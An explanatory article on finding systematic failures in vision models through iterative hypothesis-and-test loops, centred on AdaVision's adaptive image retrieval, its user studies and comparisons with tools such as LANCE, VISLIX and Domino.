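# Iterative hypothesis-and-test loops for finding failures in vision models

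## What an iterative test of a vision model involves

A vision model takes in an image and returns a class label, boxes around detected objects, a caption or, for a vision-language model (VLM), a written answer to a question. Developers mostly judge such models by their average score on an evaluation set, a fixed collection of images with known answers. A high average can hide a kind of image on which the model fails repeatedly. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), participants probed Google's commercial object detector and found that it misses stop signs and bicycles partly hidden by snow.

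A model's failures on snowy stop signs are hard to notice in an evaluation set, which may contain only a handful of such signs. Usually nobody has labelled them as snowy, so the errors are mixed in with all the others. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, attribute this problem to the "long tail" of rare things and rare combinations of things, which fixed test sets cover badly. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a benchmark on which a model is nearly perfect has few errors left to learn from.

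An iterative test is a deliberate search for such groups. A person or an automated system guesses where the model fails, gets images that fit the guess, runs the model on them and revises the guess.

### Tests, hypotheses and systematic failures

The target model is the one whose failures the tester wants to find. A test consists of one input and the behaviour the tester expects from the target model on that input. The same output can pass or fail depending on what the tester expects. For example, Gao and colleagues accepted a classifier's answer if it named any object in the image, whereas on ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark, an answer is correct only if it matches the image's single label, even when the image contains several objects.

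A hypothesis states the conditions under which the target model fails or changes its score, for example "it misses stop signs partly covered by snow". AdaVision, the tool that Gao and colleagues built, calls the matching group of images a topic. The failure rate is the share of tests fitting the hypothesis that the target model fails. A systematic failure is a group that a person can describe and on which this rate is far above the model's usual one. AdaVision calls it a bug; other work calls it an error slice. In symbols, a topic $t$ is a bug if

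$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(X \mid t)}[\text{test}(x)\ \text{fails}] \gg \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(X)}[\text{test}(x)\ \text{fails}]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $P(X \mid t)$ is the distribution of images that fit the topic $t$, and $P(X)$ is the distribution of images in general. Each test either fails or passes, so the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ on the left is the failure rate for the topic and the one on the right is the overall failure rate.

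The symbol $\gg$ ("far greater than") doesn't specify how much greater. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a common stricter version, in which the group's error minus the overall error must exceed a threshold $\tau$. They have doubts about this test because error rates vary a lot between groups, which makes any fixed threshold hard to choose, and because a group can score badly if someone sorted the images into it carelessly. They instead check whether errors become more frequent as images fit the hypothesis more closely. For example, if snow is the problem, the model should make more errors on signs with more snow on them.

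The left-hand side also averages over all images that fit the topic, including those nobody has looked at. Confirming a hypothesis therefore requires new tests on images that weren't used to form or choose it, not just the failures that suggested it.

Some hypotheses are about a model's scores rather than its errors. For example, a classifier may label every husky correctly but score huskies higher when there is snow behind them. This is attribute reliance, where the model's score for an object depends on some other visual feature, such as background or colour.

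### The four steps of a round

One pass through the loop is a round, and it has four steps.

1. Propose a hypothesis, from general knowledge, from a language model's suggestions or from failures already seen.
2. Obtain images that fit it.
3. Observe the target model's output on each image and grade it against the expected behaviour.
4. Revise: narrow the hypothesis, widen it, split it in two or drop it.

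In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) run such a loop on a 460-million-parameter vision-language model (VLM) intended for phones. A much larger VLM, the teacher, works from a written catalogue of the small model's weaknesses. Given an image with a reference question and answer, the teacher writes new questions that target these weaknesses. The small model answers, and the teacher grades the answers using the image. At the end of each round, the teacher groups the recent failures and rewrites the catalogue.

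The images come from several data sources, and the loop draws from source $s$ with probability

$$p_s \propto \frac{\epsilon}{|S|} + (1-\epsilon)\,\hat{r}_s$$

where $|S|$ is the number of sources, $\hat{r}_s$ is the failure rate so far on source $s$, and $\epsilon$ is 0.35. The second term sends more questions to wherever the model has been failing. The first keeps every source in play, so that the search doesn't settle on the first weakness it meets.

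Over successive rounds the loop rewrote every hypothesis it had started from and added kinds of failure that none of them covered, including refusals and gibberish arithmetic. The obvious worry is that the teacher both writes the questions and marks the answers, so its own misreadings of an image can enter the catalogue as the small model's weaknesses. There is some evidence that most of the diagnosis was sound: training data aimed at the diagnosed failures helped the small model more than the same amount of generic data, in all four areas that Hashmi and colleagues measured. (Part of that diagnosis came from simply running the model over labelled data, so the loop can't take all the credit.)

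### Where the images come from

A tester can retrieve real images, generate new ones from text or edit an existing one.

Few collections have a label for "stop sign partly covered by snow", so retrieval tools search by embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image or a text. Similar contents have embeddings that are close together. The tools usually use CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one embedding space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image and text networks together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training increased the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs (the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way) and decreased it for the other $N^2 - N$ possible pairings. A phrase's embedding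 is therefore close to those of the images it describes, so a tester can embed the phrase and retrieve the nearest images.

AdaVision searches in this way through LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images paired with text. Gao and colleagues warn that the search is likely to work less well for specialised material, such as satellite or biomedical images, and that it gets worse as the phrase becomes more complicated.

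Retrieved photographs have the great advantage of being real, but they show only that a feature and a failure occur together. Photographs of snowy signs may also be darker or blurred by falling snow, so the detector could be failing because of the snow on the sign, the darkness or the blur. Knowing which one is responsible matters for repairing the detector, but hardly matters for deciding whether to trust it in winter.

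To generate test images, the tester writes descriptions and an image generator draws them. The tester can then use scenes that no collection contains and vary one factor independently of the rest. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) applies the statistics of designed experiments to generated images. With five factors of two settings each, eight planned combinations can stand in for all 32, provided the factors don't interact much.

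The image generator must be able to change one factor without changing the others. Sarkar compared a generator that did this with one in which changing the drawing style also changed the object's size, by +30% for one style and −21% for another. Sarkar measured each factor's effect with an F-statistic, which is large when the model's loss differs more between the factor's settings than within them. With the faulty generator, the F-statistic for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the one for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6, so a tester who trusted that generator would have blamed style for an effect of size. Sarkar used simple procedural generators, and notes that diffusion models, which are used for most realistic image generation, separate factors less well.

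Generated images may also be harder for models in general. *What's in Common?* (2025) reports that multimodal models generally did worse on synthetic scenes than on real ones, possibly because the synthetic ones had unusual backgrounds and proportions (a rubber duck the size of a remote control). So a high failure rate on generated snowy signs is little evidence that snow is the cause until the tester has also tried generated signs without snow.

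Editing starts from an existing image and changes one thing. LANCE, the system of Prabhu and colleagues, writes a caption for a test image, has a language model alter one aspect of the caption (such as the background or an adjective), edits the image to match, and compares the target model's predictions before and after. One classifier correctly recognised a dog sled, but its prediction depended heavily on the breed of the dog. If nothing else in the picture has changed, the edit must have caused the change in output, so editing provides a test of cause that retrieval can't.

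Changing only one thing in an image is difficult. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* that current editors still make unwanted changes when given simple instructions. For example, "add glasses" alters hair and skin, and removing a sign shifts the lighting of the whole scene. They trained an editor specifically to leave everything else alone, but it cut the average pixel change outside the target area by only 8.4%. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) also proved, in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, that no method can use sample images and their labels alone to work out how an image would have looked under different conditions. This theoretical limit probably matters less for a narrow test. Testing whether a detector's output depends on snow on the face of a sign requires the rest of the picture to stay the same, but it doesn't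 require knowing how the street would have looked if it had really snowed. A sensible control is to paint the same snow beside the sign and see whether the output also changes.

Some systems combine all three sources. MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) presents MAIA, which can pull images from a dataset, generate new ones and edit them within a single investigation.

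### Open loops, closed loops and controllers

A test loop is closed if the target model's results determine what the tester tries next, and open otherwise. LANCE is open because it picks its edits without regard to how the target model did on earlier ones. GH-ESD is also open, since it draws up its hypotheses first and then checks them against a fixed set of images. Open loops are simpler and make it easier to compare models because the same tests can be run on every model. But they are wasteful. As Sarkar points out, when a model already handles 95% of its inputs, a developer learns nothing about it from most randomly generated images.

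Usage of the terms varies. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, call a question-writing model "open-loop" unless its parameters are updated from the target model's answers. Their usage would count a system as open-loop even if it words its second question in response to the first answer, whereas the definition above treats such a system as a very short closed loop.

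The controller is whatever decides the next test. It can be a person, as in AdaVision, or an automated search, which uses either a fixed rule, like the sampling formula above, or a model trained for the job, like the questioner of Jain and colleagues. It can also be an agent, meaning a language model or VLM that chooses and runs its own sequence of actions through software tools, as MAIA does.

### An invented example

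In a made-up example, a detector misses 2% of stop signs overall but 30% of those partly covered by snow. One in 200 stop-sign photos shows a snowy sign. A tester who draws these photos at random needs about 500 to collect ten misses (10 ÷ 0.02). Only two or three of the 500 will show a snowy sign, so on average fewer than one of the ten misses will involve snow, which is too few to reveal the pattern. A tester who draws only photos of snowy signs needs about 33 to collect ten misses (10 ÷ 0.30).

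The tester doesn't know about snow in advance, but could list ten candidate conditions (snow, dusk, graffiti, a sign seen from the side and so on) and try 20 images of each. That adds 200 images, for a total of 233, still less than half of 500. Twenty images are enough for snow to stand out, because it produces about six misses, while a harmless condition with a 2% failure rate has less than a 1% chance of producing three or more. The tester ends up with a description of the failure as well as the misses, and can refine it in the next round, for instance by trying clean signs in snowy streets.

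The saving depends on snow being on the list and on snowy images being easy to get. It also shrinks as the list grows. At 20 images each, a list of 24 conditions needs more images than random sampling did. A longer list also makes it more likely that some harmless condition will seem to cause failures by chance.

### Origins in the testing of language models

The method was adapted from software engineering to test language models, and later vision models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which tests a language model as programmers test a program, by its inputs and outputs alone. The user fills in a grid of capabilities (negation, names, the order of events) against types of test, such as changing a place name and checking that the output stays the same. One commercial model for judging sentiment failed 76.4% of a set of simple negated sentences.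 People have to think of CheckList's tests, which don't adapt to the failure rates it reports. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* explains that people can test anything but are slow, while automatic methods are fast but can check only narrow properties. AdaTest, presented in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), combines the two. A language model proposes many new tests modelled on earlier ones, the tool ranks them by how badly the target model does, and the user keeps the valid ones, which seed the next batch. One user started with "This is not good", which the target model read correctly, and reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which it called positive with 94% confidence. Experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. People with no technical background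 found about ten times as many as with a tool in which they wrote every test themselves, though this group always used AdaTest second, after some practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg then worked with Gao and Ilharco to bring the approach to images, where a language model can suggest what to look for but the tool still has to find the pictures.

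## AdaVision: how a person steers the search for failures

AdaVision runs an inner loop that looks for failures within a single topic, such as "stop sign", and an outer loop that suggests topics to try next. The user works in a web page where topics appear as folders and tests appear as rows, each showing an image beside the target model's output. The top page lists suggested topics, and opening a folder starts the inner loop.

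AdaVision works with classifiers, object detectors and captioning models. It needs only a model's outputs, plus confidence scores if there are any, so a tester can use it on a commercial service without access to the model's internals. Its published code is a modified copy of AdaTest, the earlier tool for language models.

### The inner loop

The user starts by typing "stop sign". AdaVision embeds the phrase with CLIP to get $q_t$ and retrieves the nearest images in LAION-5B. It runs the target model on them, and the user marks a few of the results as passed, failed or off-topic. Off-topic images include those that CLIP retrieved by mistake and those that do show a stop sign but would never come up in the model's real use, such as a cartoon sign when the model is for a car. Users don't have to mark every result, and they mark failures first because later rounds build on those.

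Most of the first images will probably show clear, well-lit signs that a good detector finds easily. Suppose the detector misses one sign with snow on it. AdaVision builds the next query partly from that picture, so the user doesn't have to guess what was special about it and type a new phrase, as they would with an ordinary image search.

It begins by sampling three of the images that the user has already marked as passed or failed. Image $j$ has the weight

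$$w_j = 1 - y_j s_j$$

where $y_j$ is −1 if the target model failed and 1 if it passed, and $s_j$ is the model's confidence in its output, from 0 to 1. The chance of drawing an image is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Here is a made-up case with a classifier and three marked images:

| Image | $y$ | $s$ | Weight | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy sign, confidently wrong | −1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 54% |
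| Sign at dusk, hesitantly wrong | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 40% |
| Clean sign, confidently right | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6% |

Over three independent draws, the clean sign has about a one in six chance of being picked at least once. Some commercial services don't report a confidence, so AdaVision sets $s$ to 1 for them. Every failure then has weight 2 and every pass has weight 0, so the passes stop influencing the search.

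AdaVision next mixes the three sampled embeddings into one, $q_i$, using random positive weights that add up to 1. It then picks a point between this mixture and the phrase:

$$q = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,q_i + \frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,q_t$$

$\theta$ is the angle between $q_i$ and $q_t$ (both scaled to length 1), and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The query ranges from the mixture of images at $\lambda = 0$ to the phrase at $\lambda = 1$. If the two are 70° apart and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the formula multiplies $q_i$ by 0.84 and $q_t$ by 0.32, and the query ends up 17.5° from the images and 52.5° from the phrase.

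This is spherical interpolation, which moves along the arc between two directions at a constant rate. It suits CLIP, which compares embeddings by angle. The choice probably doesn't matter much, because a plain weighted average with the same $\lambda$ would have ended up 15.7° from the images instead of 17.5°.

The missed pictures and the phrase both matter, because a query made only of the pictures could drift from snowy stop signs to anything snowy, while one made only of the phrase would keep returning clean signs. Because $\lambda$ is random, some queries stay close to the known failures, while others move back towards "stop sign" in general and may turn up a different kind of failure.

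Using pictures also spares the user from describing them. There is some evidence from image generation that this helps. In a study with 500 people, *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) found that steering an image generator by choosing among suggested variations worked more than twice as well as rewording the prompt. (Those people were making images, not looking for a model's errors, so the comparison is loose.)

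AdaVision then retrieves the query's nearest neighbours and drops any image whose cosine similarity to an earlier test is above 0.9. Without this filter, the nearest neighbours of a picture the model got wrong would often be copies of it. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. However, the filter can also remove photographs that would make excellent controls because they differ only in the feature under suspicion, such as a photograph of the same sign without the snow.

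AdaVision runs the target model on the remaining images and sorts the results to show likely failures first. It sorts them with a support vector classifier, a simple model that learns a boundary between two groups of labelled examples. The classifier's input is two CLIP embeddings joined end to end, one of the image and one of the target model's output as text. The output matters because the same photograph of a banana on a kitchen counter passes if the model answers "banana" and fails if it answers "microwave". Predicted failures far from the boundary go to the top of the list, and predicted passes far from it go to the bottom. If the user has marked anything as off-topic, another classifier moves likely off-topic images to the end.

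Both classifiers take less than a second to train, so AdaVision retrains them every round on the user's latest marks. The user sees a predicted pass or fail next to each test and can start skipping the predicted passes once the predictions seem accurate. This saves a lot of marking, but the user may miss a kind of failure unlike any they have marked so far if it is among the predicted passes.

After a few rounds, the folder called "stop sign" may contain mostly snowy signs. The user can then rename it "stop sign partly covered by snow", which changes $q_t$ and redirects the search. Gao and colleagues describe each round as a step of hill-climbing towards a group of images with a high error rate. The search can therefore stop at a group near its starting point even when other groups have higher error rates. Because the search collects images that resemble failures, the share of failures in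 the folder will usually be higher than the topic's true failure rate. Estimating that rate requires new tests retrieved using only the topic's name.

### The outer loop

After finding the failures in one folder, the user needs another topic. Gao and colleagues found that people can mark images easily but struggle to think of new topics, even for a single object such as a stop sign, so they used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to generate them.

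In the first of two phases, GPT-3 completes prewritten templates with the object's name filled in, such as "List some unexpected places to see a stop sign". Other templates ask for odd varieties of the object, unexpected colours, things that usually appear beside it, things of the same shape, artistic representations of it and conditions that would make it hard to see. The templates amount to broad hypotheses about why vision models fail. Asking for unexpected places, for example, can catch a model that relies on the background. Snow on a stop sign would most likely come from the template about conditions that make the object hard to see.

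In the next phase, AdaVision puts GPT-3's answers into a new prompt along with the topics on which the target model has failed most. The worst topics go last, because GPT-3 tends to give more weight to the end of a prompt. If the target model often failed on snowy signs, GPT-3 might suggest signs behind branches or caked in mud. The target model's results therefore steer the choice of topics as well as images. But GPT-3 receives only the topics' names, so it can't take into account that the missed signs are all tilted unless the user has put "tilted" in the name.

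The user reads the suggested topics and opens the ones that seem interesting and important. The list needs high recall (the share of worthwhile topics that it includes) but not high precision (the share of its suggestions that are worthwhile). If only three of twenty suggestions are any good, the user loses perhaps half a minute reading the other seventeen. If the list leaves out snow, the user may miss a failure involving snow. A bad suggestion can't create a false finding by itself, since the target model still has to fail on actual images. Low precision would become a problem only if the list grew so long that reading it took up the whole session.

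### What the user contributes

AdaVision's software can find similar images on which the target model fails, but it can't determine whether they form a group that anyone can name. The user has to name the folder of images so that someone else can fetch more of the same kind and check whether the model fails on them too. The user also decides which failures are relevant by choosing topics and marking unrealistic images as off-topic.

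People also decide what counts as a failure. In the user studies, Gao and colleagues told participants testing the object detector to mark a failure only if it found none of the stop signs (or bicycles) in a picture. They asked participants testing the captioning model to imagine a product for visually impaired customers and to look for captions that would badly mislead them. Mistakes about number, colour, gender or age didn't qualify. A stricter tester would find more failures in the same images, so failure counts from different sessions are comparable only if the testers followed the same written rules.

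Jain and colleagues argue that human-led discovery covers too little because cognitive biases limit where people look, and they use this to argue for automating the search. In AdaVision, the bias would enter mostly when users pick topics, since they never test suggestions that look dull to them. The templates probably help a bit, because they show users ideas they wouldn't have had. Users could also test a few dull-looking suggestions in every session, which would take little effort. Gao and colleagues found that users discovered nearly twice as many failures with the adaptive features as with a plain CLIP search, but a person chose the topics in both versions, so this result doesn't show whether people choose badly.

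### Where the method breaks down

In the inner loop, CLIP embeds the phrase and the images, supplies the similarity score for removing duplicates, and provides the inputs to the classifiers that sort the results. If CLIP doesn't represent a distinction well, only the user can detect it, by looking at the images. This is the main reason to expect trouble with specialised images. Gao and colleagues note that any large unlabelled collection or an image generator could replace LAION-5B, so a hospital could supply its own scans. That would fix the lack of scans, but it wouldn't help if CLIP puts healthy and diseased tissue in nearly the same place.

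Complex phrases fail for a related reason. CLIP is especially weak on relations where order matters, so "a car behind a bus" may retrieve much the same images as "a bus behind a car". The user can compensate by marking the wrong images as off-topic, and a few correct examples will steer later queries toward the intended relation. But marking each image takes time, and if the first page contains no correct example, the user has none to steer later queries with.

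LAION's builders kept only the image–text pairs that CLIP judged to match, discarding about 90% of the candidates. This filter was presumably more likely to remove pictures that CLIP finds hard to recognise, which may be hard for other vision models too. The sample settings in AdaVision's code also give some weight to how attractive an image is. This seems an odd choice for a tool that looks for failures, since many failures are likely to involve ugly, badly lit photographs.

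The method also gets slower as the target model's output gets longer. A user can tell at a glance whether a stop sign has a box around it, but has to compare a caption with the picture phrase by phrase. Checking a VLM's answer to a question can take even longer, and the question itself may be faulty. Automating the search doesn't remove this work. *FuzzingRL* (2026) trains a model to write questions that VLMs answer incorrectly, yet its evaluation relied on human judges, who marked GPT-4o's answers and flagged questions that couldn't be answered from the image. AdaVision's sorting is probably also less useful for long captions, since one wrong noun may barely change the caption's embedding.

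Pass and fail marks also have limited value for repairing some models. They are enough for a classifier, because the user already knows that the picture shows, say, a banana. But repairing a detector requires correct boxes, and repairing a captioning model requires correct captions. AdaVision collects neither, so someone has to add them afterwards, unless the developer uses a training method that can learn just from knowing that an answer is wrong.

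### What became of the components

The released version of AdaVision relies on parts that are now old or no longer available. Its default retriever uses *clip retrieval*, an open-source package for building and searching CLIP indexes, to query an index of LAION-5B. Such an index stores embeddings in a form that a computer can search quickly, so someone with an ordinary computer could look through billions of images. LAION, the non-profit that built the dataset, was still extending the service in January 2023, when its *CLIP-Retrieval Update* (2023) announced an index for a larger CLIP model.

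On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) said that its datasets contain only links to the public web, not images. It took the dataset offline, along with all the derivatives it could reach. The search index also went offline. Fondant, an open-source data-processing project, later noted that the dataset and index were both offline and that no alternative existed.

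LAION re-released the data as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations (LAION, 2024). Researchers can get its 5.5 billion image–text pairs if they state their affiliation and agree to conditions. *Structured Captions* built a training set of 19 million images from it. But AdaVision needs the public search index, and LAION doesn't mention restoring that in its announcement.

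A tester can build a smaller index. Fondant built and published one from another web collection, DataComp. Of the links it tried, 72% still worked, which gave 9.25 million images, and embedding them took four graphics cards a little over eight hours. At that speed, the same four cards would need about 200 days for all of Re-LAION-5B, and longer with the larger CLIP model that AdaVision uses. Fondant's index is about 600 times smaller than Re-LAION-5B. This hardly affects a search for "stop sign", but it leaves far fewer images of rare scenes. If Re-LAION-5B held 6,000 good pictures of snowy stop signs, one would expect Fondant's index to hold about ten.

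For many testers, the better replacement is an index of their own images. The clip-retrieval package can build one, and *CLIPSE* (2025) describes a small search engine that researchers can run on their own datasets. A company with years of dashcam footage would get images similar to those its detector will process, which LAION-5B could not guarantee.

GPT-3 is much easier to replace. Gao and colleagues used the text-davinci-002 version, which is several generations old, but the outer loop only needs a model that can continue a list. A current VLM could also look at the failed images before suggesting topics, and might notice that all the missed signs are tilted.

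### Later tools with a person in the loop

The nearest successor to AdaVision is *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a tool for object detectors from a team based largely at Bosch. The team cites AdaVision as an earlier interactive tool and shares the view that experts should be able to test their own ideas about where a model fails. The big difference is that VISLIX works entirely on a fixed validation set and never fetches new images.

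VISLIX starts with the detector's false detections and missed objects on that set. It embeds each error with its surroundings, using a region twice the size of the box, because the cause of an error often lies just outside the box. (In one example, the detector labelled three barrels as a car, and the wider view shows that they are in a motorcycle's sidecar.) A clustering algorithm then groups similar errors. To explain an error, GPT-3.5 generates up to ten questions about the picture for LLaVA, a VLM, and summarises the answers. The user can browse the groups on a map, draw a new group by hand or type a description to retrieve errors with matching explanations.

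Six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance tried it. One noticed a dense patch on the map that the algorithm hadn't marked as a group, selected it and found people with horses. Only 32% of the "person" detections in this group were correct. The experts also found cases where the detector was right and the label was wrong. A program that trusts the labels would have recorded these as failures.

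Another expert wanted to know whether snow affects the car detector, typed "Car in the snow weather" and got a group with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, compared with about 0.80 and 0.78 for the detector overall. The group contained 5 false detections and 8 missed cars, which means those scores rest on only 3 correct detections. VISLIX also searches only the errors, then adds correct detections that lie close to them. This can easily leave out snowy cars that the detector found without difficulty, so the low scores are partly a result of the search method. The expert's hypothesis was reasonable, but the group provided very little evidence for it. With AdaVision, the expert would next have retrieved a few dozen new photographs of snowy cars and counted the passes as well as the failures.

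Two of the six experts called the language models' explanations superficial, and some of the explanations were wrong. For one group of dog errors, the explanation was that the detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of the dog, but more likely they were covering the dog. VISLIX lets users edit the explanations for this reason. The groups were still useful for repairing the detector. Yan and colleagues trained the person detector for one more pass on images similar to those in eight of its error groups, which raised its mean average precision, a standard detection score, from 0.754 to about 0.787. Extra training on the original data lowered it to 0.727. They measured this on the validation set in which the experts had found the groups, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

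The explanations that VLMs give for their answers are slow to judge, so *ExCritique* (2026) scores each one automatically, for instance on whether the image supports it. Its interface shows the scores alongside a map of the dataset so that a person can pick out suspicious cases. A study with sixteen people compared it with a spreadsheet-style tool. The scores are estimates, so users have to check them as well as the explanations. Like VISLIX, it is for examining existing results.

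Recent systems that generate new tests in every round tend to use a model in place of the person. In the loop that Hashmi and colleagues built for their phone-sized VLM, the teacher model gives each question an expected answer and a tag for the weakness it targets. It then grades the replies as pass, partial or fail and rates the severity of each failure from 1 to 5. A written rubric sets in advance the judgments that an AdaVision user would make image by image. For example, an answer that repeats itself until it hits the length limit gets the worst rating, even if it began correctly. This allows far more tests than a person could mark, but no one looks at the failed images to decide whether a failure matters or whether the answer key is wrong.

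## AdaVision: what the user studies and comparisons found

Gao and colleagues reported three experiments with AdaVision in 2022 and 2023. The target models were among the best of that time. Newer models may not make the same mistakes, so the experiments are now more useful for comparing ways to search for mistakes.

### Adaptive search against plain text search

The first experiment tested only AdaVision's adaptive image search, which uses images the model has already got wrong to help form the next query. Gao and colleagues fixed 12 broad topics, six for a classifier and six for an object detector. The classifier topics were "a photo of a banana" and the same phrase for a broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. The detector topics were "a photo of a stop sign on the road" and the same phrase for a cyclist, motorcycle, car, person and animal. For each topic, they took the first 100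 images from the adaptive search and the first 100 from a search using only the phrase, and one author marked them all.

They then plotted the number of failures found against the number of images retrieved, averaged over the 12 topics. The two searches start out the same because the adaptive search uses only the phrase until somebody marks an image. The broad topics have low failure rates, so searching with the phrase alone finds failures slowly. Once the adaptive search has a few failures to work from, its curve steepens, and it finishes clearly above the other.

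Both searches used the same phrases, the same image collection and the same number of images, so this is good evidence that adaptive retrieval itself helps. But the curves show the total number of failures regardless of kind, so thirty photographs of bananas on kitchen counters count for more than one photograph each of ten different problems. A search for images similar to the last failure will naturally do well on this measure. It would also have been better if someone other than an author had marked the images, though there is little room for opinion about whether a detector missed a stop sign.

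### The user study

The second experiment tested whether the tool helps people. Gao and colleagues recruited 40 participants from universities and companies, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. Each participant tested one of three models:

| Task | Target model | Users | Subjects | Minutes per round | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
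| Classification | ViT-H/14 | 16 | banana, broom | 20 | 0.588 |
| Object detection | Google Cloud Vision | 16 | bicycle, stop sign | 15 | 0.882 |
| Captioning | OFA-Huge | 8 | kitchen, elementary school | 20 | 0.967 |

ViT-H/14 is a large image classifier, and OFA-Huge is a captioning model from Alibaba that led its benchmark at the time. Gao and colleagues picked topics on which failures would be hard to find. For example, ViT-H/14 correctly classified about 90% of ImageNet's banana and broom images.

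Each session took an hour on Zoom. Participants watched a short video, practised for ten minutes on a different subject (a wine bottle, a fire hydrant or a garden) and then tested in two rounds, one with the full tool and one with a reduced version. In the reduced version they could type any phrase, retrieve matching images from LAION-5B and see the model's output on each, but the search didn't adapt to what they marked. Each person tested a different subject in each round. Gao and colleagues randomised the subjects and the order of the two versions, which should have prevented practice from favouring either version.

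Users found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. The effect size *d* in the table measures how consistent this gain was. Judging from the test statistics Gao and colleagues report, *d* is the average gain per user divided by the standard deviation of those gains. If the gains followed a bell curve, about 72% of users would find more failures with the full tool on classification, 81% on detection and 83% on captioning. All three differences were statistically significant, but the captioning figure comes from only eight people.

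In the user study, 28 of the 40 users found at least one systematic failure with the full tool, compared with 16 with the reduced version, and 12 found two or more, compared with 1. Even with the full tool, 12 users found none, which seems to reflect how strong the models were and how strict the marking was.

For this count, a systematic failure meant a topic in which the user had collected 10 failures (8 for the detector). Participants then had to move to another topic, so that nobody could keep adding failures from a single weakness. But this standard sets no minimum failure rate. A user who found eight missed stop signs among 300 pictures would have met it, even though the detector missed fewer than 3% of them. The standard also favours the adaptive search, which is designed to fetch more pictures like the first failure. Someone using the plain search might have noticed the same weakness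 but run out of time with six examples. So the 28 and the 16 probably reflect how quickly people could collect examples more than how many weaknesses they noticed. The same goes for the 12 and the 1, since a user who reaches ten failures late in the round has no time to reach ten in another topic.

The weaknesses seem real. ViT-H/14 often labelled a banana on a kitchen counter as a microwave when no microwave was present, and it tended to predict a cauldron when an image contained a witch's hat. Google's detector missed snow-covered stop signs and bicycles. OFA-Huge made mistakes about oven mitts and about musical instruments held near the mouth. Gao and colleagues attribute some of these errors to misleading associations, such as counters with microwaves, and others to difficult images or missing knowledge of the world. They didn't test these explanations by editing the images.

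Users also found the task easier with the full tool, rating its difficulty at 3.05 out of 5, against 4.10 with the reduced version, according to Gao and colleagues. This is weaker evidence than the failure counts, because participants could see which version had more features and may have guessed which one they were supposed to prefer. In the exit survey, 84.6% of users said they couldn't have found these bugs with their existing error-analysis tools. That answer applies to AdaVision as a whole, including the plain search through five billion images, which the reduced version also had.

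### Which feature helped

The reduced version lacked three features: adaptive retrieval, the automatic pass and fail predictions that sort the results, and GPT-3's topic suggestions. Because Gao and colleagues removed all three together, the user study can't show how much each contributed to the near doubling.

The first experiment fills part of this gap by showing that adaptive retrieval finds more failures within a fixed topic, so at least some of the users' gain probably came from retrieval. There is less evidence for the topic suggestions. Of the 34 people who used them, 24 said they were helpful for exploration, but people can enjoy reading suggestions that don't lead them to any failures. Neither experiment provides separate evidence for the automatic predictions. They might have saved a lot of marking, or users might have ignored them.

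The tool has three features that can each be on or off, which gives eight possible versions, and the study compared two of them. Four versions, chosen by Sarkar's method, would be enough if the features didn't interact, but they probably do. Sorting likely failures to the top helps more when the search has retrieved plenty of them, and a good topic suggestion helps more when the search can quickly exploit the first failure. Testing all eight versions would settle this but would need many more participants. The question matters mainly to someone building a new tool who has to decide which parts to copy, since AdaVision's users get all the features together.

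### The comparison with Domino

The third experiment compares people using AdaVision with an automatic method, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). Domino embeds every image in a labelled evaluation set with a model such as CLIP. It then fits a mixture model, which divides data into overlapping clusters, to group images that look alike and on which the target model makes similar errors. It describes each cluster with whichever of many candidate phrases has the embedding closest to the cluster's average. To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 cases in which they knew where a model was weak. Domino identified 36% of the weak groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

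Gao and colleagues ran Domino on ImageNet's validation images for six classes (banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle) to get five groups of images per class. They described the groups in two ways. Domino's original method fills the blanks in templates such as "a photo of [blank] and banana" with words proposed by BERT, an older language model. Their own variant uses OFA-Huge to caption every image in a group, then keeps the caption closest to the group's average.

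For AdaVision, one person per class spent up to 20 minutes testing ViT-H/14, and Gao and colleagues took the five topics with the most failures. The resulting 30 topics include "banana in wooden woven basket", "broom in closet", "candle by window in snowstorm" and "translucent sandals". They then used each method's descriptions to retrieve new images from LAION-5B and measured how often the target model failed on them:

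| Source of the images | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase naming only the object | 1.33% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation set | 11.47% | 23.67% |
| Domino, BERT descriptions | 8.6% | 20.44% |
| Domino, OFA descriptions | 7.33% | 25.45% |
| AdaVision topics | 28.47% | 56.93% |

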